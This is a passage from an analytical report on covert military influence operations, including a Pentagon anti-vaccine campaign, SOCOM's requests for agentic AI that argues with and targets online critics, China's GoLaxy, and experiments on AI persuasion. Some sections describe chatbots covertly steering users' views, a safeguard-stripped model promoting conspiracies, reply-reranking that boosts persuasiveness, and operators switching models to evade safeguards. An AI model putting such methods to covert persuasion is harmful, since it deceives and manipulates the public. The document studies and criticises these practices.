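The same investigation revealed a covert campaign that began in the spring of 2020 and disparaged Chinese medical aid. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former military officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. Their operators posed as Filipinos and called Chinese masks and vaccines fake. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that China was hiding pork gelatin in its vaccine. The manufacturer, Sinovac, has said it used no pork.

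The officers involved saw themselves as responding to China, whose officials had suggested without evidence that an American service member brought the virus to Wuhan. China was gaining goodwill by offering vaccines abroad while the United States put its own population first. One senior officer said of the vaccines, "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". Doubts about an untested vaccine were reasonable in mid-2020, but calling it fake went much further. The campaign continued after Sinovac's vaccine reached the Philippines in March 2021.

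At least six senior State Department officials objected. Their opposition might once have ended the plan, because the Pentagon used to need embassy approval for such operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when acting against China or Russia. Congress had also explicitly authorized clandestine influence operations outside areas of active hostilities. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but continued. The National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about Covid still appeared that summer.

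Nobody has measured the harm these posts did. Together the accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many people wary, and distrust of China was common. If the posts did as badly as the tweets in *Unheard Voice*, few people read them. Low readership would be a poor excuse, since the operators hoped for a large audience.

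### The Pentagon's review

Facebook's complaints led to an internal review in late 2021, which grew after *Unheard Voice* appeared. In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the undersecretary of defense for policy, gave military commands until October to account for their online psychological operations, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. The Washington Post's *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* reported that Pentagon policy discouraged falsehoods, but no specific rule required these operations to use truthful information.

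A senior defense official later told Reuters that the Pentagon had rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders again have to work closely with American diplomats, and the new policy restricts messages aimed at broad populations. These changes would have made the vaccine campaign harder to approve, but the official did not describe any new requirement to tell the truth.

The reviewers also criticized the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for failing to hide where the fake accounts came from, and military leaders for controlling their contractors too loosely. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services. That is about ten times what DARPA spent on its entire social media program, SMISC.

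### Seven news sites and a purchased audience

*Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes a newer network of seven news sites that publish in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian, Spanish and Korean. Renée DiResta, a co-author of *Unheard Voice*, began with two sites that The Intercept had reported on in April 2026 and searched for others with the same underlying code.

Four of the seven sites share a web-tracking tag with an older site that named Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics IT, which ran the original Trans-Regional Web Initiative from 2008, was buying Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta cautions that the advertising does not prove who commissioned the sites or controlled their articles.

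Posts from the sites' main X accounts had more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of these went to the Spanish-language account of Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America, which averaged about 250,000 views per post across 227 posts. Its English-language account carried similar stories and averaged 18 views per post. The Spanish account had few followers, and its views repeatedly jumped into the hundreds of thousands or millions, then fell to almost nothing. Someone had very probably paid to promote the posts, although X has no comprehensive public archive of advertisements in which to check this.

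A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so 67 million views are evidence of a large advertising budget but little evidence of persuasion. Still, the contractor seems to have solved the problem that defeated the 2022 accounts, without many fake personas or any advance in AI. The Intercept did find an AI-generated newscaster on one site's Instagram account.

The Entorno Diario articles were mostly accurate, and a check of 42 promoted ones found only one major factual error. But about 70% of the 553 pages that DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none appeared to portray its role in the region favorably. The propaganda lay in choosing and combining facts. For example, one article linked a woman's fatal stabbing in Bogotá to a Chinese company that was more than two years late in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her somewhere farther away. The stabbing and the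 delay were both real, but a reader could easily conclude that the company shared the blame for her death, and the article was a palter if the editors intended that conclusion.

Some suspicious readers asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the stories were true. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never identified the sites as American-funded. The sites' notices mentioned US government money but not the military. DiResta found only one user who correctly named the source of the funding.

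### What Special Operations Command has asked for

SOCOM publishes lists of technology it wants companies and researchers to develop. The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) reported that a section on influence first appeared in October 2022. The Intercept (2024) described a request from SOCOM's Joint Special Operations Command. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* covers the 2025 list.

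| Date | What the command wanted | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Deepfakes, collection of social and local media, and a way to take over internet-connected devices to learn which messages people might accept | Influence operations, "digital deception" and disinformation campaigns |
| Reported October 2024 | Invented people with photographs, video and voices that neither humans nor software would recognize as fake | Gathering information from public online forums |
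| 2025 | "Agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems" that read online discussion and reply to it, and simulated societies for testing messages | Increasing the scale of influence operations |

Of the three requests, only the 2024 one has collecting information as its stated use, although invented people who can join a forum could also be used to argue in it. SOCOM wanted software similar to StyleGAN, an image generator, and the SemaFor teams had learned to detect images made by its third version. One part of the Defense Department was therefore seeking undetectable fakes after another part had been funding tools to detect them.

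An agentic system is a language model that carries out a series of steps with little supervision, and a multi-LLM system divides the work among several models. SOCOM wanted both because online discussion moves too fast for its personnel. The software would answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material for friendly arguments to cite. It would also examine people who tried to discredit its messages and send them messages designed to influence them personally.

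SOCOM also wanted to test campaigns on models of "entire societies". DARPA's SocialSim results give some reason to doubt that this would work, since the best simulated users only repeated past habits. Language models can produce more varied characters, but a planner would still have to check the characters' reactions against those of real people.

### What a wish list proves

The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces the February 2023 version of SOCOM's announcement, which includes the steps for getting a contract. A bidder first submitted a one-page chart. If the command was interested, it asked for a paper of up to five pages, then a full proposal. SOCOM preferred projects costing $3 million to $15 million and lasting two to five years, in applied research or advanced technology development (codes 6.2 and 6.3). It would accept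 speculative ideas, but warned that other priorities "may preclude awards".

The announcement proves that officials wanted these abilities and were willing to say so in public, but not that anyone built them, that they worked, or that a commander was allowed to use them. The Modern War Institute at West Point replied to the deepfake story that the military explores a wide range of technologies and that this request was "not entirely scandalous".

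But the announcement is better evidence of intended use than DARPA's notice for the Diplomacy program. SOCOM runs influence operations and wrote the request for its own forces. It told bidders that the likelihood of their work becoming part of a military system was of "paramount importance," and it wanted the results within five to seven years.

The Intercept's articles describe requests but name no contract awards. Asked about the 2025 list, a SOCOM spokesman said the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities", under a policy that requires human oversight and decision-making. His statement confirms the command's interest but does not identify a product or a test. The $493 million contract is firm evidence that the military buys clandestine influence services, but Reuters' account of it does not mention agentic AI.

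SOCOM's ordinary budget for influence equipment was modest. At a conference of the defense industry association NDIA, officials listed $5.37 million in fiscal year 2023 research and development funding for a program that included loudspeakers, printing and portable broadcasting. Other accounts could also pay for AI projects, so spending on them could exceed this figure.

### GoLaxy and other foreign operations

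The most detailed public evidence of comparable foreign work concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson, who teach at Vanderbilt University, released the company's internal papers in 2025 in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Brett Goldstein is a former Defense Department official. A New York Times report excerpted in the AI Incident Database says an employee unhappy about pay and conditions appears to have leaked the papers. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing election work. After the newspaper contacted it, the company began deleting references to its national security work from its website.

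The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab analyzed the 399 pages, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes its findings. GoLaxy held about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, and detailed files on 170 Taiwanese politicians. It planned to sort people in Taiwanese news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, and to create at least 100 virtual characters that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. Its client list included a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

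The data files show that GoLaxy had moved well beyond planning. But many of the papers are sales pitches, and a company looking for customers has reason to exaggerate. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence of what the company could do with current models. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy.

Goldstein and Benson drew a more alarming conclusion in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), writing that GoLaxy was already conducting a new kind of subtle, AI-generated propaganda. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, studied the wider Chinese industry and found that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing. Most products help human commenters by assigning tasks, distributing talking points and tracking performance. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble establishing fake personas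 on Facebook.

Mareike Ohlberg's interpretation fits the evidence better because it explains both the size of the archive and the small number of known accounts. It is not entirely reassuring, though, because language models can make up for much of Chinese firms' shortage of staff who write foreign languages well. Crude accounts can also do damage without persuading anyone, by flooding a discussion or reporting someone's posts until a platform takes them down.

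Chinese operators use language models. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes one group that used ChatGPT to write social media comments and then performance reviews about that work for their bosses. People were evidently still managing the operation. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported banning two more groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's reports are valuable evidence because it can see how customers use its models, but it has a commercial stake in the debates those groups were trying to influence.

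Russian operators, like the Americans, have posed as journalists. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory (2022) tied a set of accounts to the people behind a fake right-wing news outlet aimed at Americans before the 2020 election. Meta linked that outlet to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that Russia was also automating its influence operations with AI and that "the program is not very good".

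American, Chinese and Russian operations have all used fake people or disguised news outlets. The main difference in the public evidence is that GoLaxy combined propaganda with files on an entire population, whereas SOCOM only requested tools for studying audiences. Much of what each government does is secret, so this difference may reflect what has leaked.

### The case for going on the offensive

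Advocates argue that rivals already use these methods and that the United States can't compete without automation. "Ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise," a senior defense official said during the 2022 review, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon demands audit of fake social media accounts used in psychological operations*. William Marcellino of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, told The Intercept that countering automated campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses."

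Erol Yayboke makes the fullest case for this automation in *Channeling Augustus*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He argues that a good message fails if it reaches the wrong people or arrives at the wrong time. One group of AI agents could find the sources that matter in a country, another could collect and filter what they publish, and others could suggest when and where to send a message, or write it. People would approve the sources and keep control at several points. He would forbid use of the tools on Americans and any content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, which analyzes public sentiment with AI, so firms like his could profit if the government took his advice.

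His restriction on civilian harm would, in principle, have ruled out the vaccine campaign. But he also writes that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets, and he does not say whether an agent would be allowed to pretend to be a local resident. Many civilians would object to such deception even if the message did them no physical harm.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", since a system built to counter propaganda could also spread it. She also warned that outsiders can hijack agents and that agents may publish things nobody intended. Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor who sat on a State Department advisory board, worried that Americans would distrust information from their own government. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, opposed answering disinformation with deepfakes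 and said any military use would need review and oversight.

Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, said he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers wrongly believed that a raid was coming by helicopter on Wednesday instead of by boat on Tuesday. Deceiving an enemy about an attack is an old and limited practice, whereas SOCOM's 2025 request would cover public arguments among civilians.

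Marcellino is probably right that a few officers can't answer thousands of automated posts, but a government could use the same software to publish accurate replies under its own name instead of inventing people to post them. The American operations also did not obviously lack messages. The accounts in *Unheard Voice* posted constantly but had almost no audience, and Entorno Diario gained viewers once someone paid for them. More writing by AI agents would not have solved the lack of an audience. Agents that reply to particular people might do better, since a reply reaches the person it answers, but judging whether it would change that person's mind requires evidence about AI persuasion.

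### Americans in the audience

US law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at American audiences. Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted Americans, and SOCOM says its online operations do not target them.

This limit was easier to apply to leaflets dropped over Korea, which could not reach the United States, than to posts on X, which can reach anyone. Millions of people in the United States could read Entorno Diario's Spanish articles, and another site in the network, BlueShift News, publishes in English about space. The Arabic-language site bought Facebook advertisements specifically for Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, but people there may share its articles with relatives in the United States. The prohibition concerns whom the military targets, so the fact that an American read an article does not by itself show a violation.

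Automated conversation would make the problem worse, because software would have to classify each person it answered as American or foreign. If an influence system matched the scam-fighting bot SIENNA's 260,000 replies a day, and 1% of those replies went to Americans misclassified as foreigners, it would send Americans 2,600 replies a day.

The 2025 request to examine and influence people who discredit SOCOM's messages is especially hard to reconcile with the prohibition. Americans at Stanford, Graphika, Reuters and The Intercept did much of the work to expose the operations described here. SOCOM did not ask for permission to target them, and the existing limits should protect them, but a search for SOCOM's most effective critics would probably find Americans.

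## Does this research make influence operations more capable?

Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has asked for software that argues with strangers online, and other parts of the Defense Department pay for research on persuasion and deception. The argument that this research makes influence operations more capable has these premises:

1. The research produces knowledge or tools that persuade or deceive people.
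2. What works in an experiment also works in an operation.
3. The people who run influence operations adopt it.
4. Without the research, they would not have had it as soon.
5. Attackers gain more from it than defenders do.

Critics need the first four premises to reach their conclusion, and the fifth only to show that the research does more harm than good. Because any premise could be false, the premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each of the first four had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

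### Persuasion in paid experiments

Language models can change people's opinions, at least when researchers pay people to talk to the models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a language model, and rate it again. Compared with a control group, the models moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the view the models were assigned. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points. These figures are average shifts on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

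Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be persuasive. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims, since instructing one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

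Telling the model about a person's initial opinion, politics or background made surprisingly little difference, adding 0.4 points on average. This suggests that an audience map like the one DARPA wanted from its INCAS program would not help much in writing a different message for each group. However, the researchers did not test appeals to "sacred values", and a map can also help an operator decide whom to contact.

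The team also made a small model more persuasive by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the small model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But the model that scored the replies was a specially trained GPT-4o, so an operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would have to replace it.

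*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions more. Coaching that showed debaters what the AI would have written in their place did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. Without these limits, it wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly.

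Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared some of the models with real campaign advertisements. The chatbots were more persuasive, but a typical conversation had seven turns and an advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so the extra time may explain some of the difference. The instruction to use facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the method from the 2025 study does not work for every model.

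Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Packing the conversation with information was the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. The AI's effect on action was mainly among people who already sympathized with the cause, while its effect on opinions was mainly among people who did not.

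| Experiment | People | Measure | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 9.4 points | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters | 4,055 | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 12.9 points | 8.3 (elite debaters) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 2,888 | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | 6.6 (professional canvassers) |
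| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 12,988 across both topics | Share taking the assigned side | 20.3 points | 13.5 (advertisement) |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage | As above | Share taking the assigned side | 13.6 points | 5.9 (advertisement, adjusted from an earlier study) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | Share who signed | 12.8 and 19.7 points in two experiments | Not tested |

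Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the effect a month later. In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Such a short-lived effect may be enough to influence a vote next week, but not to change a country's opinion of an ally.

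The first premise is therefore true of research on language models, but less clearly true of the defense programs. Nobody tested whether DARPA's anti-fraud bots could change minds, and DARPA-funded researchers found that only 10.9% of suggestions from Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, changed people's moves.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

An influence operator can rarely pay people to sit through a 14-minute conversation, the typical length in the debater study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they changed its instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, it quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,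 whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted it by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a finer measure, the average of three questions on a five-point scale, the quiet persuasion had a small but detectable effect of 0.05 points, compared with 0.49 points for the open conversation.

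Two things account for this tenfold gap. First, many people never received the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.05-point effect by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.1 points for those who heard it.

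That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the message was also less persuasive when people received it. The chatbot wrote about 54 words on basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded by the time it was measured, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. People who heard the argument more often were no more persuaded, but the group with the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

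The experiment is a better model of a company manipulating its own customers than of a military operation. Velez and colleagues paid participants, who knew they were in a study, to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas a stranger on social media can ignore a fake account. But an operator can seek out people who are already arguing about a subject, and need not be as restrained as the experiment was. SOCOM's 2025 request was for software to do roughly this. A public reply of two or three sentences probably has more in common with the chatbot's passing remarks than with a long private conversation, but none of these experiments tested such replies.

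Longer posts and articles have a similar problem. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of about 7 points on people who had agreed to read it, but most of the covert accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 had hardly any readers. Buying advertisements, as the Pentagon's contractor did for its newer sites, can put a post on millions of screens but does not make people read it to the end.

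The cost of getting people's attention also reduces the savings from automation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional campaigning. These estimates come from simulations and include the cost of reaching people. Chatbots may therefore save money, but the paper also found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

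Felix Simon reaches a similar conclusion about elections in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. Simon expects AI to have little effect on results in the near future and worries more that it will steadily erode trust in institutions. An experiment that measures support for one policy would not detect that kind of harm.

### From research program to influence unit

Influence operators have adopted commercial AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The operators included state media, Iranian propaganda institutions and marketing firms, and most used Claude for office work. A French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment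 contracts for a radio station, score its journalists' articles for political loyalty and recommend whom to dismiss. An operator in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to order invented news in batches.

Most of the content drew little or no genuine response. The widest reach came through broadcasters that already had an audience, including the radio station. In one case, operators cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Impersonation of this kind doesn't need to attract an audience because it exploits trust the real person has already earned, so the low response to ordinary fake accounts is a poor guide to how dangerous it could be.

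Anthropic sees only operations that use its own model, and it stopped some of them before they could build an audience. Engagement is also an incomplete measure of harm. OpenAI argues in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that counting likes and retweets misses the point of Chinese operations that combine online manipulation with coercion of dissidents and foreign critics. Such operations can frighten critics into silence without changing their minds.

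There is much less public evidence that influence units have adopted the results of defense research. The nearest documented case concerns DARPA's More Eyes program, which developed ways to gather information through crowdsourcing. Poulson writes in *Mai Tais, More Eyes, and Mercenaries* that one of the officials behind the program left DARPA two months after co-authoring a report on it and began pitching his company as a successor. The Army's 1st Special Forces Command later used the techniques for "tactical information warfare", according to a contract that Poulson's organization published. This is a path from a research program through a company to a military command, but the techniques were for collecting information, which can help someone plan a message without making it more persuasive.

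DARPA clearly wanted its influence research to reach military and intelligence users. DARPA (2020) told bidders for its INCAS program that it would consult "operational stakeholders" throughout and help prepare the tools for handover to users. When a bidder asked which analysts would receive them, DARPA declined to give details but said it expected the tools to be useful across the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. It also barred teams from actively engaging with the people they studied, which ruled out a suggestion to run an advertisement and see how people reacted. The research therefore did not involve influencing anyone, although that is the job of some of its possible users.

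An earlier DARPA program came closer to what an influence unit needs. *Quantitative Crisis Response* states that many tools can show whether a bomb hit its target, but none can rigorously assess the effects of messages on social media. DARPA set out to build largely automated tools for "operational partners". With a reliable measure of effect, an influence unit could drop messages that fail and repeat those that work. The operators of the 2022 accounts evidently did not manage this. DARPA's stated intention is not evidence that the tools worked or that an influence unit adopted them.

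DARPA sometimes hands over programs publicly, even in a secretive field. Sirota (2019), in *Air Force takes ownership of DARPA cyber warfare program*, reported that the Air Force was taking over Plan X, which had developed tools for planning cyber operations. One of the original contractors won $95 million to continue the work. The lack of a comparable announcement for a persuasion program is only weak evidence that no large transfer has happened, because the Pentagon would have little reason to advertise a tool for clandestine influence. The third premise is well supported for commercial language models but largely unproven for defense research.

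### What operators would have had anyway

Even a documented transfer would matter less if the operator could have bought something similar. SMISC, DARPA's main social media program, cost about $50 million over several years. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was about $160 billion, or more than $50 million every three hours. Most of that money does not pay for research on persuasion, but it sustains a system that finds audiences and shows them messages.

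Influence operators already use that system. DiResta found that Kontur Novosti, one of the seven news sites linked to the Pentagon, ran Facebook and Instagram ads aimed at particular regions of Ukraine, including Odessa and Kharkiv. To run them, the operators needed a budget and a Meta account, but no new method from a defense laboratory.

Automated writing is a similar case. DARPA asked for "automated content generation" in 2011, but the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed used commercial models released more than a decade later. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different stages of an operation.

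Losing access to one model may not stop an influence operation. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that some users moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement made Claude too troublesome. Mali's government ran a surveillance platform locally with other models. Although this reporting concerns surveillance, a propagandist could make the same switch.

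The persuasion experiments did not depend on the Pentagon either, and their results would probably exist even if DARPA had never funded work on influence. The UK AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, took part in the three studies led by Kobi Hackenburg. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the comparison with campaign advertisements and the eight-week chatbot experiment.

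A critic can reply that small sums shape a field when they pay for things that other researchers then use. DARPA hired Lockheed Martin to build a testbed for INCAS and supply social media data. It also paid a University of Maryland laboratory to create evaluation data with known answers and help get the tools to users. A researcher who wants to publish quickly has good reason to choose a problem that comes with data and a scoring method. DARPA also funded Maryland's dataset of labelled lies from the game Diplomacy, which later researchers could use to train detectors.

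The effects of such funding can last for decades. Velez and colleagues cite a 1959 paper by Carl Hovland, who had developed his methods on Army recruits. The paper discusses why experiments and surveys give conflicting results about attitude change, the same problem that now makes paid conversations with chatbots hard to interpret.

This reply is strongest for research that few others would pay for, such as detecting coordinated foreign campaigns. It is much weaker for research on persuasion by language models, which researchers can do by renting a commercial model, recruiting people online and asking them ordinary survey questions. Defense money seems to make the most difference to research that helps propagandists less directly. The fourth premise could still be true of a secret program, or of a tool designed for a foreign audience that no advertiser wants to reach, but the public evidence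 does not establish it.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is better at spreading falsehoods or correcting them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively.

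Defenders had some advantages. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more skeptical than they were at the start. When the model was instructed to use accurate arguments, promoting conspiracies raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking them still lowered it by about 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

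A propagandist could get around much of this. The corrections worked on people still in the experiment, but a fact-checker outside it would have to find everyone who had heard the false claims and persuade them to listen again. An operator who runs an open model can leave out the instruction to be truthful. Listeners also offer little protection, because in the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied.

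Persuasion research also suggests defenses. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors put the same questions to a chatbot over time and check whether its answers become more political. They also cite 2026 studies in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people from political persuasion and models became less persuasive when people thought they were biased. A government or a platform could use both findings to protect the public, though a propagandist could use the second to sound more balanced.

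Research on detecting forgeries and bots favors defenders more clearly, even though a forger can use a published detector to check a fake. Research on detecting campaigns favors them less clearly. Brian Kettler, the program manager for INCAS, told The Washington Times (2021) that the tools were for detection, but that later countermeasures might keep messages from being memorable or going viral. If the military learned how to make an enemy's messages less memorable, it would also learn something about making its own more memorable.

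The fifth premise is therefore doubtful for detection research and unsettled for persuasion research. Laboratory results are close to even between attackers and defenders. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can choose the subject and the timing, but both sides compete for the same limited attention.

### Which research helps most directly

From most to least directly useful to an influence operation, the kinds of research rank as follows:

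| Kind of research | What an operator could take from it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software developed for influence units, such as the agents SOCOM requested in 2025 | Automated replies and simulated audiences | Public evidence that anyone has built it and that it works |
| Training and testing language models to persuade | Instructions and training methods with measured effects | People willing to have a long conversation |
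| Audience analysis, models of how messages spread, and measurement of effects | Whom to contact, what to discuss and whether it worked | Reliable data on the population, and something persuasive to say |
| Bots that deceive scammers | Software that keeps up a false identity in conversation | Evidence that it changes opinions, and more languages |
| Agents that negotiate in Diplomacy | Methods for choosing promises and betrayals | A way to score real political outcomes |
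| Detection of forged media and bots | A way to check whether a fake will pass | A convincing message and an audience |
| Detection of lies told by people | Hardly anything, since the signs of lying are unstable | Nearly everything |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. Persuasion training ranks higher because researchers have measured its effects on tens of thousands of people, while personalizing the message added less than half a point. But if attention is the main obstacle, finding people who already care about an issue may help an operator more than a better argument would, for example when the goal is to gather a crowd outside an embassy. The petition experiment supports this view, since AI was best at getting existing sympathizers to act.

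Most of DARPA's public programs are in the lower half of the table. INCAS, SMISC and Quantitative Crisis Response are higher because they dealt with real audiences, and Quantitative Crisis Response also dealt with whether messages have any effect. Critics have a stronger case against these three programs than against the Diplomacy agents, even though machines that lie and betray their allies sound more sinister.

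## Disclosure: who should know who paid, and for what

To judge how much a project could help an influence operation, outsiders need to know who paid for it and what use the sponsor had in mind. Researchers can name the funder in their papers and tell experimental subjects who is sponsoring the work and why. An agency can tell the public and legislators how it means to use the results. The people running an influence operation can tell its audience who is speaking. Each disclosure protects different people, and a project can include some of these disclosures without the others.

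### Funding notes and ethics statements

Both DARPA-funded Diplomacy studies described earlier name the agency. In the 2024 study of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues list two agreement numbers but not the programs behind them. In the 2025 paper on the lie detector CTRL-D, Wongkamjan and colleagues list one award number and say the award came from FACT, the program on slowing down conversations with AI. That number also appears in the 2024 study, so a reader who compares the two papers can identify one of the 2024 study's programs. The other is probably SHADE, which paid for the Maryland team's Diplomacy agents.

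The ethics statements reach different conclusions. The 2024 statement says that AI's abilities to deceive and persuade "do not significantly risk society". That is defensible for Cicero, which persuaded people less often than human players did. But the same paper concludes that mastering Diplomacy requires systems that can use communication "as a tool of persuasion, deception, and negotiation". The ethics statement considers only Cicero, not the more persuasive systems that this conclusion describes.

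The 2025 statement calls the work a "double-edged sword" because acknowledging deception may help future systems hide it. This is more candid, but it doesn't say who might build such systems or how the detector would help them.

Neither paper describes a military use. The 2024 paper mentions safer AI in everyday negotiations as a future benefit, and the 2025 paper discusses scams, phishing and trading. But Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in 2021 that SHADE was meant to help military commanders, and in 2023 that FACT was for "a variety of military applications". Another FACT team announced in *DARPA FACT AIE Award* (2024) that it would work on language models' unreliability in "mission-critical workflows", which could be military or civilian.

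According to the University of Maryland's description of FACT, DARPA wanted "conversation-shaping algorithms" that would infer people's assumptions, views and intentions from what they said, then question those assumptions and propose "course changes". The stated purpose was to make people think more critically. Software that can infer what someone believes and steer the conversation accordingly would also be useful for persuading them, and a reader who sees only the word "friction" in a paper is unlikely to think of that use.

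University researchers may know no more about the military's plans than their readers do, but they had read the call for proposals and could have told readers what it asked for.

### What experimental subjects learn

The people who played against Cicero in 2024 knew much more than the soldiers and townspeople in the early persuasion experiments. Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited them from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. The players consented, knew the purpose of the study and could leave at any time.

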